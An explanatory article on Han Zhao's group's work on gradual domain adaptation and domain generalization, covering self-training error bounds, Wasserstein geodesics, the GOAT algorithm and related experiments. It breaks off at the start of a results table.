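# Han Zhao's group on gradual domain adaptation and domain generalization

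## The problem of changing data and the group's approach

Han Zhao, a machine learning researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works with students and colleagues to keep classifiers accurate when their data change. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The standard theory assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. When that assumption fails, accuracy can drop sharply without any sign in the training results. Between 2022 and 2024, Zhao's group published three connected results: a bound on the error of a classifier that adapts through a sequence of small changes, an algorithm called GOAT that generates missing steps in such a sequence, and a family of algorithms called ISR that look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training datasets. The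 bound and ISR come with proofs under stated assumptions, while GOAT's design is based on the bound. The experiments use fairly small classifiers of images, text and tables.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives examples such as sensors that drift as they age, changing road conditions for self-driving cars, and neural signals that change within a day for brain-machine interfaces. Unlabelled data keep arriving in each case, but labelling a new training set each time is often impractical.

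In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its label does not. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, while each class looks the same as before. A change in the relation between features and labels is harder to handle than either, because the same features can then have a different label.

### Three settings

A learner's options for handling a shift depend on the data available to it. A collection of yearbook portraits illustrates two of the settings. For *A Century of Portraits* (2015), Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues gathered 37,921 front-facing photographs of students at 115 American high schools, taken between 1905 and 2013. Smiles grew broader over the century, and women's hair went from the finger waves of the 1930s through the Afros and bouffants of the 1970s to the long straight hair of the 2000s. Men mostly kept wearing suits. The usual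 task is to classify each portrait as male or female.

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 2,000 portraits, from 1905 to 1935. It correctly classified 98% of other portraits from those years, but only 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled data from a source domain (here the early portraits) and unlabelled data from a target domain (the late ones). It usually adapts from one to the other in one step. Adapting in one step with the method described below raised accuracy on the late portraits only to 77%.

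In *gradual domain adaptation* the learner also has unlabelled data from intermediate domains between source and target. With 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years in between, the same method, applied in stages, reached 84% accuracy with no additional labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) used a longer period, with a source of 1905 to 1930, a target of 2010 to 2013 and about 34,000 portraits in between, so accuracies from the two papers are not comparable.

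*Domain generalization* allows no data from the target, not even unlabelled data. The learner has labelled data from several training distributions, called environments, and must do well in a new one. A common test is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

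A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing average loss on the training data. Its accuracy was 97.3% on test data weighted like the training data, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. Here the background is a spurious feature, and the bird's appearance is an invariant one because its relation to the label is the same everywhere.

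Waterbirds fits the definition of domain generalization imperfectly. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, treat each background as one environment, so the test images contain only the same two kinds of scenery as the training images, in different proportions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still includes experiments on the dataset, and on a harder version with no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training. In that version, a learner cannot tell from the labels alone whether the bird or the background matters.

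### Pseudo-labels and the distance between domains

The adaptation method in the portrait experiments is self-training. A classifier $h$, trained on the source, predicts a label for every unlabelled input $x$ in a new dataset $S$. These predictions are pseudo-labels. A new classifier $h'$ then learns from them as if they were true:

$$h' = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{x \in S} \ell\big(f(x), h(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which penalizes disagreement, and $f$ ranges over the classifiers the learner may choose. Gradual self-training repeats this step for each domain in turn. A classifier trained on early portraits labels slightly later ones, a new classifier learns from those labels and labels the next batch, and so on up to the target domain.

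Kumar and colleagues proved that without regularization, such as a limit on the size of the classifier's weights, training on the old classifier's predictions may change nothing, because the old classifier already agrees with them. With the limit, the new classifier has to put its boundary at some distance from the data, so the boundary moves as the data move. When they removed regularization in the portrait experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

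Self-training also needs most of the pseudo-labels to be right. They usually are after a small shift, but after a large one most may be wrong, and the new classifier then learns the errors. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case with a single intermediate domain in which a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong, and self-training directly on the target does not improve it.

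To say how small a shift is, the group uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the source consists of points at 0 and 1 on a line and the target of points at 4 and 5, each point carrying half the mass. Moving 0 to 4 and 1 to 5 takes every point a distance of 4, so the average is 4. No plan can do better, because the mean of the target is 4 units above the mean of the source. The general definition has a parameter $p \ge 1$:

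$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left(\inf_{\gamma} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan that specifies how much mass goes from each $x$ to each $y$, $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them, and the infimum takes the smallest value over all plans. With $p=1$ this is the average distance in the example. Larger values of $p$ weigh long moves more heavily, and in the limit, $W_\infty$, only the longest move counts. If the source has a hundred points at 0 and the target has ninety-nine at 0 and one at 50, then $W_1$ is 0.5 and $W_\infty$ is 50. Kumar and colleagues used $W_\infty$ in their analysis, and the group's analysis also covers every finite $p$.

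The choice of distance affects what counts as a gradual change. If the source data lie at 0 and 1 and the target data at 4 and 5, an intermediate dataset could lie at 2 and 3, or it could mix all four original points in equal parts. By $W_1$, both datasets are 2 away from the source and from the target. By $W_\infty$, the dataset at 2 and 3 is still 2 away from each, but the mixture is 4 away from each, as far as the source is from the target, because some of its mass must still move the full distance in one step. Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training did not help when the intermediate domains were mixtures of this kind, so a sequence of datasets can change gradually by $W_1$ without helping gradual self-training.

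### Why matching features is not enough

The group started from a negative result about one-step adaptation. A popular approach at the time was to learn features with the same distribution in the source and target domains. One network turns inputs into features, a second predicts from the features which domain an input came from, and training adjusts the first until the second does no better than chance. Meanwhile, a classifier learns to predict the source labels from the same features. Researchers hoped that a classifier that did well on the source would then also do well on the target.

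In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved that matching the source and target features and achieving low source error need not give low target error. Their simplest example maps every input to the same point, so the two domains match perfectly but the features carry no information about the label. Source error would usually be high too, so one could object that training would never settle on such features. Their main counterexample avoids this objection because its source error is low.

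Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. A single rule, "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", labels both domains correctly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match exactly. But the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both land on 0.75. The labels disagree in this way at every point except the boundary, so any prediction is right for one domain and wrong for the other. A classifier's error rates on the two domains therefore always add up to 1, and a classifier with no error on the source is wrong on the entire target.

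Zhao and colleagues also gave a condition under which matching does work. For source error $\varepsilon_S$, target error $\varepsilon_T$ and true labelling rules $f_S$ and $f_T$, they proved

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\}$$

The middle term measures how far apart the two input distributions are, and the last measures how often the two labelling rules disagree. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and matching the distributions while keeping source error low is enough. After the transformation in the counterexample, the first two terms can be zero while the last is 1. Training on unlabelled target data can reduce the first two terms, but checking the last requires target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), written at the same time, similarly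 concluded that success often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities the learner cannot observe.

A separate theorem in the 2019 paper concerns label proportions. If features have identical distributions in both domains, a classifier that uses them must assign label 1 to the same share of examples in each. If half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples have label 1, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points. The theorem also covers partly matched features, but its bound is much looser. For fully matched features in this example, it guarantees only that the total is at least about 7 points. Zhao and colleagues noted that the bound need not be tight. In the interval counterexample, where both domains have equal label proportions, the bound is zero although the errors add up to 100 points.

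They also trained a feature-matching network on pairs of handwritten and street-number digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern is expected from the theorem, although the curves alone do not rule out other causes of the decline.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and two co-authors returned to the problem in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). They called matching overall feature distributions "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ, and turned to matching features within each class. Matching within each class may not be enough either, according to *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024), which builds on the 2019 inequality.

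The group's later work uses information that the one-step setting lacks. Gradual adaptation uses unlabelled data from between the domains, and domain generalization uses labels from several environments. In the 2019 paper, an invariant representation has the same distribution in both domains, whereas in the ISR papers an invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, a property the counterexample lacked.

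### The people and the papers

Zhao completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 under Geoffrey Gordon, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and became an assistant professor at Illinois in August 2021. Zhao's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Haoxiang Wang as a doctoral student co-advised with Bo Li, and Yifei He, Haozhe Si and Gargi Balasubramaniam as students. The error bound and the first ISR paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, and Yifei He, Wang and Zhao presented GOAT at a workshop there. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined the bound and GOAT, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2024. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended ISR from two classes to many and to predicting continuous quantities. Zhao and Si returned to domain generalization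 in 2025 with a paper on moment alignment, included in the University of Illinois list of Zhao's publications.

Zhao has worked with two people named Bo Li. The co-author of these papers was an assistant professor of computer science at Illinois, according to the conference slides by Wang, Zhao and Li (2022), and the two later articles list Li's affiliation as the University of Chicago. The other, listed on Zhao's CV, is a former undergraduate mentee from the Harbin Institute of Technology who went on to a doctorate in Singapore. The former mentee is probably the "B. Li" of two other papers with Zhao, one on semi-supervised domain adaptation (2021) and one on an "invariant information bottleneck" for domain generalization (2022).

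## How error grows when a model adapts step by step

Gradual self-training turns a source classifier $h_0$ into a target classifier $h_T$ in $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the classifier $h_{t-1}$ assigns pseudo-labels to $n$ unlabelled examples from the next domain, and $h_t$ is trained on them. The method uses no true labels after the source domain, so a mistake at one step can become training data for the next. Adding steps makes each shift smaller but gives mistakes more chances to build up, and theorists have tried to work out how these effects balance.

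### The 2020 bound: errors multiply

Kumar and colleagues analysed linear classifiers, which compute a score $w \cdot x + b$ and use its sign as the label, with a limit $R$ on the length of $w$. They measured error by the ramp loss, which is 1 for an example on the wrong side of the boundary, 0 for one on the right side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and between 0 and 1 for the rest. Since $w$ has length at most $R$, an example with zero loss lies at least $1/R$ from the boundary. If no example of either class moves further than $\Delta_\infty$, and $\Delta_\infty$ is less than $1/R$, only examples that were already on the wrong side or close to the boundary can be on the wrong side after the shift. A classifier with loss $\alpha$ on the old domain therefore mislabels at most a fraction $\alpha/(1 - R\Delta_\infty)$ of the new one.

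These wrong pseudo-labels count twice in the proof. They limit how well any classifier can fit the pseudo-labels, and they also separate a good fit to the pseudo-labels from a good fit to the true labels. The result for one step is

$$\text{new loss} \le \frac{2}{1 - R\Delta_\infty} \times \text{old loss} + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain. At $R\Delta_\infty = 0.1$ the factor is 2.2, and ten steps multiply the error by about 2,900. Even a source loss of 0.1% then gives a bound above 1, which is no information at all. Smaller steps help little, because the factor never falls below 2.

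Kumar and colleagues built an example that shows this kind of growth. The examples lie on a line with the boundary at 0. The negative examples stay at −10, and most positive examples start near 1, but a few sit at −0.1, on the wrong side. Every two steps, another batch of positive examples moves to 0.5 and then to −0.1, and each batch is twice as large as the one before. The old classifier labels them negative once they cross, so the new classifier keeps the same boundary. The error roughly doubles every two steps until half of all examples are wrong, although one classifier could have labelled every domain perfectly. Kumar and colleagues concluded that slower growth would require stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they thought a different algorithm was unlikely to work.

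The same bound guarantees zero target loss after any number of steps if the source loss is zero, the classes are separable in every domain and unlabelled data are unlimited. In one case with a single intermediate domain, the positive example moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3) to (1, −1/3), and the negative example is its mirror image through the origin. A source classifier that uses only the vertical coordinate is right on the first two domains and wrong on the whole target. Retraining on the middle domain with the limit on $w$ forces the classifier to rely mainly on the horizontal coordinate, because the vertical one no longer gives enough margin. The retrained classifier is right on the target, so the theory proves that gradual adaptation helps in this case.

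### The 2022 bound: errors add

Wang and colleagues replaced the multiplying factor with a sum. Their theorem covers two-class problems with inputs in a ball of radius 1, and it rests on three further assumptions:

- The classifier is $R$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Rd$.
- The loss is $\rho$-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most $\rho$ times any change in the output or the label.
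- The class of allowed classifiers is simple enough that its ability to fit random labels on $n$ examples shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

These conditions admit many neural networks and losses, whereas the earlier proof needed linear classifiers and the ramp loss.

The first step of the proof, Lemma 1, concerns one fixed classifier $h$ on two domains $\mu$ and $\nu$. A transport plan pairs each labelled example $(x, y)$ of one domain with an example $(x', y')$ of the other. Within a pair, the classifier's output differs by at most $R\|x - x'\|$ and the label by $|y - y'|$, so the loss differs by at most $\rho(R\|x - x'\| + |y - y'|)$. Averaging over all pairs and choosing the cheapest plan gives

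$$|\varepsilon_\nu(h) - \varepsilon_\mu(h)| \le C\, W_p(\mu, \nu), \qquad C = \rho\sqrt{R^2+1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average loss on a domain. With $\rho = R = 1$, a shift of 0.05 changes the loss by at most about 0.07. The Wasserstein distance here compares inputs together with their labels, so a learner with unlabelled data cannot compute it directly.

Next comes the cost of one round of self-training. By Lemma 1, the old classifier does almost as well on the new domain as on the old one. The proof then takes the new classifier to agree with the old one on all $n$ examples, which gives the two the same loss on that sample. Their losses on the whole domain can then differ only by a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. One step therefore adds a term proportional to the shift and a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $T$ steps add

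$$O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

to the source loss, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between consecutive domains. The growth is already linear at this point.

Wang and colleagues were dissatisfied with this version because it always gets worse as $T$ grows, while experiments had found a moderately large $T$ to be best. They turned to online learning, the theory of learners that receive data in sequence. Standard results there bound the loss on the latest domain by the average loss over all domains so far, plus a measure of how much the domains differ and a term that shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If each domain counted as one item, terms of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ would remain even with unlimited data per domain, so they counted each example as one item instead. The algorithm is the same, but it is now described as a learner that stores examples until it has $n$,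 retrains, and empties its store. The sequence then has about $nT$ items, and the terms shrink to order $1/\sqrt{nT}$. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe this step as treating pseudo-labels as if they were the truth.

The final result, which holds with high probability, is

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

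The first term is the source classifier's loss on the source domain. $T\Delta$ is the path length, the total distance covered on the way to the target. $T/\sqrt{n}$ is the sampling error that builds up over $T$ rounds of pseudo-labelling, and $1/\sqrt{nT}$ reflects the total number of examples seen. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted.

Wang and colleagues call this an exponential improvement, which is true in terms of $T$. The new bound is consistent with the example in which error doubles, because the two analyses measure shifts differently. The steps in that example are all about the same size under $W_\infty$, but they keep growing under $W_1$ because each batch that crosses the boundary is twice as large as the last. The path length therefore grows exponentially too, and a bound linear in path length allows the same growth in error. The new bound is also not always smaller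 than the earlier one. In the example with a single intermediate domain, the earlier bound gives zero loss on the target, while the path length alone makes the new bound greater than 1.

### The shortest path and the number of steps

The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality: going from source to target through other domains cannot be shorter than going directly. Hence

$$W_p(\mu_0, \mu_T) \le W_p(\mu_0, \mu_1) + W_p(\mu_1, \mu_2) + \dots + W_p(\mu_{T-1}, \mu_T) = T\Delta$$

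with equality when the domains lie in order along a Wasserstein geodesic, a shortest path between the two distributions. Suppose again that the source has points at 0 and 1 and the target has points at 4 and 5. An intermediate domain at 2 and 3 gives a path length of 2 + 2 = 4, the minimum. A detour through 6 and 7 gives 6 + 2 = 8.

An intermediate domain at 1 and 2 also gives the minimum, 1 + 3 = 4, so path length alone doesn't justify spacing the domains evenly. He and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the domains should lie "uniformly" along the geodesic. The 2020 bound supports that advice better. It requires every step to be shorter than $1/R$, and for a fixed number of steps and a fixed total distance, the product of its factors is smallest when the steps are equal.

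The choice of $p$ matters too. Under $W_1$, an equal mixture of source and target points also lies on a shortest path, but such mixtures did not help in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. With mixtures of barely rotated and strongly rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for adapting in one step. Under $W_2$, the path through the mixture has length 5.1 instead of 4, so the bound distinguishes the two paths when $p$ is larger than 1.

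Wang and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of steps. It assumes a cap $\Delta_{\max}$ on the average step and a distance $L$ from source to target:

$$T^* = \max\left\{\frac{L}{\Delta_{\max}},\ \tilde{O}\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{n}}\Big)^{2/3}\right)\right\}$$

With $n = 2{,}500$, $\Delta_{\max} = 0.05$, $L = 1$, and the hidden constants and logarithms set to one, the first quantity is 20 and the second is $(1/3.5)^{2/3}$, or about 0.43. (Keeping a factor of 2 from the derivation would lower 0.43 to 0.27.) The best number of steps is the larger of the two, 20, which is how many steps of average size 0.05 it takes to cover a distance of 1. The first quantity would determine the answer for other numbers too, because with constants of one the second is always below 1 and a path needs at least one step.

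Without the cap, taking many steps no longer lowers the bound. Along a geodesic, $T\Delta$ equals $L$ for any $T$. In the example, the terms added to the source loss total 1.04 for one step and 1.40 for 20 steps, so the bound is lowest when the model adapts directly to the target. Restoring the logarithms can move the minimum to a larger $T$, but the bound is then too large to limit the actual error rate. For a three-layer network, the largest logarithmic term is about 27 at $T = 1$ and 19 at $T = 20$ if its constant is one, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

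### Whether the theorem shows that adaptation helps

Lemma 1 holds for any classifier in the class, including the source classifier with no adaptation at all. Applied to $h_0$ on the source and the target, and combined with the triangle inequality, it gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h_0) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + \rho\sqrt{R^2+1}\; W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + \rho\sqrt{R^2+1}\; T\Delta$$

This bound is no worse than the one for gradual self-training, and it has no sampling terms. Given the paper's lemma, the theorem limits how much error can accumulate during adaptation but does not prove that adapting the classifier is better than leaving it alone. Both results are upper bounds, so the adapted classifier may still do much better in practice.

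A second limit is the assumption that the new classifier reproduces every pseudo-label in the sample. A classifier that does so can still differ from the old one on other data. In the example with a single intermediate domain, the retrained classifier agrees with the old one on every intermediate example but has a better boundary for the target. The proof does not use such improvements, and it applies equally to a classifier that never changes.

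That case can occur because self-training without regularization may return the old classifier. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with soft pseudo-labels, which are probabilities such as 0.8 instead of definite labels, because the old classifier already fits its own probabilities as well as any classifier can. Their remedy, label sharpening, turns each probability into a definite label. In their experiment on rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with both regularization and sharpened labels, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with soft labels. Even with 20,000 images per domain instead of 2,000, the unregularized version stayed at about 55%, more than 30 points below the regularized one.

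With regularization and sharpened labels, however, the new classifier may disagree with some pseudo-labels, a case the 2022 proof does not cover. Kumar and colleagues showed that this kind of self-training can double a classifier's loss even when the data do not shift. The one-step result of Wang and colleagues implies that the loss would stay the same if there were no shift and unlimited data, so it cannot hold for this version of the algorithm without the extra assumption. The result also describes the algorithm least well in the versions that work best in experiments.

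### Experiments on the number of steps

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction that there is a best $T$ by running gradual self-training on four datasets with a three-layer network. Two of the datasets are modified versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Source | Intermediate data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 5,000 upright digits | 42,000 digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees | 10,000 digits rotated by 60 degrees |
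| Color-Shift MNIST | 5,000 digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 45,000 digits with values raised by 0 to 1 | 10,000 digits with values raised by 1 |
| CoverType | 50,000 forest plots nearest to water | next 400,000 plots | 50,000 plots farthest from water |
| Portraits | 1,000 portraits, 1905–1930 | 34,000 portraits, 1931–2009 | 1,000 portraits, 2010–2013 |

The task on CoverType is to predict the type of forest from 54 features of a location. For each dataset they tried three values of $n$ and a range of $T$, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. Target error fell and then rose as $T$ grew, as they had predicted.

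The rise is consistent with errors accumulating over many rounds. The fall is harder to interpret because each domain had the same number of examples, $n$, regardless of $T$. A run with 20 steps therefore used ten times as many unlabelled examples as a run with two, so its advantage could come from the additional data, the smaller shifts or both. Varying $T$ while holding the total number of examples constant would separate the two explanations.

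An earlier comparison by Kumar and colleagues separates the effect of order from the effect of the amount of data. They pooled all the unlabelled data from the intermediate and target domains and self-trained on it repeatedly. On rotated digits this reached 38.0% accuracy, against 87.9% for going through the same data in order. On the portraits the figures were 78.9% and 83.8%. At least on these datasets, the comparison gives stronger evidence than the theorem does that the gradual order itself helps.

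### Labels or more structure

Zhao also studied the case where the intermediate domains have labels. In *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared the final classifier with the one that has the lowest average loss across the domains. Their bound on the gap contains terms that shrink with more domains or more data, and a term $3T\rho\Delta$, where $\Delta$ now limits the size of every step. Labels remove pseudo-labelling errors, but an error term proportional to path length remains. At the time, they considered it unclear whether exponential growth could be avoided without labels, and they cited the bound of Wang and colleagues as concurrent work.

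To reduce $\Delta$, they trained a network to find features in which consecutive domains lie close together. On the portraits, accuracy rose from 86.9% for direct adaptation to 87.8% with five domains and 90.5% with nine, then stayed between 90.5% and 91.5% with up to 14. They took this as a sign that there is an optimal number of domains, although the figures look more like a plateau than a peak. On a dataset of satellite images, a convolutional network did worse with gradual adaptation (36.9%) than with direct adaptation (41.9%). Only a model with a memory of earlier domains did better than direct adaptation, at 43.5%.

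Error need not accumulate if the data satisfy stronger assumptions. Kumar and colleagues had already proved this for two classes that each form a round Gaussian cloud. They showed that a constrained form of self-training finds the best classifier at every step if the clouds move slowly relative to the distance between them, the initial classifier is close to the best one, and unlabelled data are unlimited.

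Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) generalized the idea with a different algorithm in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. At each step, their method trains a classifier to do well on the worst distribution of a known type, such as a pair of Gaussian clouds, within a set Wasserstein distance of the current pseudo-labelled data. A "compatibility function" $g(\eta)$ gives the lowest worst-case error that the classifiers can achieve within distance $\eta$. If the error is $u$ before a step, it is at most $g(2\lambda u + \eta)$ afterwards, where $\lambda$ is the weight their version of the distance gives to changing a label.

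The shape of $g$ therefore determines how error grows. If $g$ has a slope above $1/(2\lambda)$, the bound grows exponentially. If $g(\eta)$ is at most $\eta/(3\lambda) + \alpha$ for some constant $\alpha$, each step carries over at most two thirds of the previous error and adds a fixed amount, so the total never exceeds three times that amount. For Gaussian clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose centres stay at least $L$ from the midpoint between them, the error is at most $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ after any number of steps, provided no step is longer than $L/3$. At $L = 11\sigma$, this bound is about 0.1%. Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee weakens as steps accumulate. On digits rotated in 15-degree steps up to 60 degrees, the method beat gradual self-training by 8 percentage points on the last domain.

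Saberi and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee than Wang and colleagues, but only when the type of distribution is known in advance. Later authors have mostly built on the 2022 bound. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) credits it with reducing the dependence on the number of domains from exponential to linear. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) uses path length to measure how far a chain of domains deviates from the best route. According to *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), recent work has focused on making each adaptation step more robust and generating intermediate domains where real ones are missing.

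## Generating the missing intermediate domains

Gradual self-training needs data from domains between the source and the target, but in practice there may be little or none. GOAT, the algorithm by He and colleagues, generates the missing domains from the available data. It pairs source examples with target examples and places new points on the straight line between each pair. This approach is based on the error bound, which is lower when the domains follow a Wasserstein geodesic than when they follow a longer path.

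The bound only partly supports this design, because it does not predict that adding domains along the geodesic reduces the error. It also assumes fresh examples in each domain, whereas GOAT builds all its domains from the same examples. A better reason to add domains is that smaller shifts usually lead to fewer wrong pseudo-labels.

### How GOAT works

An encoder first turns each input $x$ into a list of features $z$. In the image experiments, the encoder is the network's first two convolutional layers, and the remaining layers are the classifier. He et al. train the encoder by gradual self-training on the given domains and then keep it fixed.

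GOAT then looks for the cheapest way to turn the source features into the target features. For $m$ source and $n$ target examples, a transport plan is a table of weights in which $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from source example $i$ to target example $j$. The optimal plan is

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(z_{0i}, z_{Tj})$$

where $c$ is the cost of a move, each source example sends out a total of $1/m$, and each target example receives a total of $1/n$.

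Every pair with a positive weight contributes one point to each generated domain. For $t = 1, \dots, T-1$, domain $t$ is

$$\mu_t = \sum_{i,j} \gamma^*_{ij}\, \delta\!\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\, z_{0i} + \frac{t}{T}\, z_{Tj}\right)$$

where $\delta(z)$ is a point at $z$. Finally, GOAT runs gradual self-training through the generated domains to the target. The generated points get pseudo-labels, even though each has a labelled source example as one of its parents.

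Suppose the source points are at 0 and 1, the target points are at 4 and 5, and the cost is squared distance. Moving 0 to 4 and 1 to 5 costs 16 on average, while the crossed pairing costs (25 + 9)/2 = 17, so the optimal plan keeps the points in order. With $T = 4$, the generated domains have points at 1 and 2, at 2 and 3, and at 3 and 4. Each step has length 1, and the whole path has the minimum length of 4. If the cost were plain distance, the two pairings would tie, and the crossed one would put both points at 2.5 halfway along the path.

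The weights matter when the two datasets differ in size. If the source has points at 0 and 1 and the target has points at 4, 5 and 6, the point at 0 sends a third of the total mass to 4 and a sixth to 5, and the point at 1 sends a sixth to 5 and a third to 6. The halfway domain then has points at 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

If some real intermediate domains are available, GOAT treats each consecutive pair of domains as a source and a target, and generates new domains between them. Three given domains, together with the original source and target, form four consecutive pairs, so generating three domains per pair adds 12, for a total of 17.

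Finding the exact plan for $n$ examples on each side takes time of order $n^3 \log n$. He and colleagues also describe a faster version, which adds an entropy term that favours spreading the mass over many pairs. It takes time of order $n^2$ but needs more memory, because its plan generally has $n^2$ positive entries, while an exact plan needs at most $2n - 1$. For 50,000 images on each side, that is 2.5 billion entries instead of at most 99,999. To reduce the number of entries, they propose setting tiny ones to zero or dropping target examples that get no clear label when the plan carries over the source labels. Their experiments used an exact solver.

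### Why GOAT interpolates features instead of pixels

Interpolating between two images along a straight line can miss the true intermediate images. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 90 degrees takes it to (0, 1), and halfway through the turn it is at about (0.71, 0.71). The midpoint of the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle traced by the rotation, so no rotation reaches it. Similarly, averaging an upright digit and a rotated one pixel by pixel gives two faint digits on top of each other instead of one digit at half the angle.

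Straight-line interpolation may work better in a feature space where rotation looks more like movement in one direction. He and colleagues illustrated this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs images from them. Interpolating between codes, unlike interpolating between pixels, produced digits at intermediate angles.

He and colleagues also tested different layers as the encoder on Rotated MNIST, with two given domains and four generated ones per gap. The second convolutional layer gave the highest accuracy, much higher than interpolating the raw pixels. Accuracy fell with deeper layers. They then used the second layer in all their image experiments, including the setting in which they had chosen it.

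Another test kept the interpolation but changed the pairs. Random pairs, whether weighted randomly or equally, brought little gain over gradual self-training without generated domains. The optimal plan did much better and came close to the true pairing, which matches each digit with its own rotated copy. The gain therefore depends on the pairing. A true pairing exists here only because the target consists of the same 50,000 images as the source, turned by 45 degrees. The yearbook portraits have no such pairing because the source and target show different people.

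### The assumption about labels

The error bound uses the distance between joint distributions of features and labels, but GOAT can measure only the distance between feature distributions. He and colleagues therefore assume that the label depends on the features in the same way in every domain. They write that the distance between the joint distributions then reduces to the distance between the feature distributions.

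This does not follow from the assumption. Suppose the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it in every domain. One domain has all its mass at 0.49 and the next has all its mass at 0.51, so the distance between their features is 0.02. In the proof of the bound, the distance between two labelled examples is $\|x - x'\| + \|y - y'\|$. By that measure the domains are 0.02 + 2 = 2.02 apart, about a hundred times the distance between their features.

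The missing condition is a limit on how fast the label can change. If moving the features by a distance $d$ changes the label by at most $Kd$, the joint distance is at most $1 + K$ times the feature distance. In the example, $K$ has to be at least 100, which gives a bound of 101 × 0.02 = 2.02. When an empty gap of width $s$ separates the classes, $K = 2/s$ is enough, but no finite $K$ works if the classes touch. Zhuang, Zhang and Wei (2024) assume a condition of this kind in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow*, requiring the true labelling rule, as well as the classifier, to be Lipschitz.

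Without such a limit, the shortest path between the features may give a poor bound. Suppose inputs at 0 and 4 have label −1 and inputs at 2 have label +1. Stopping at 2 on the way from 0 to 4 leaves the length of the feature path unchanged but increases the length of the joint path from 4 to 8, because the label changes by 2 on each step.

### Results with and without real intermediate data

He and colleagues compared GOAT with gradual self-training on the given domains alone, using zero to four given domains and one to four generated domains per gap. They ran each setting five times and reported 95% confidence intervals. The table shows percent accuracy for gradual self-training, then for GOAT with its best number of generated domains.

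| Dataset | None given | Two given | Four given |
|---|---|---|---|
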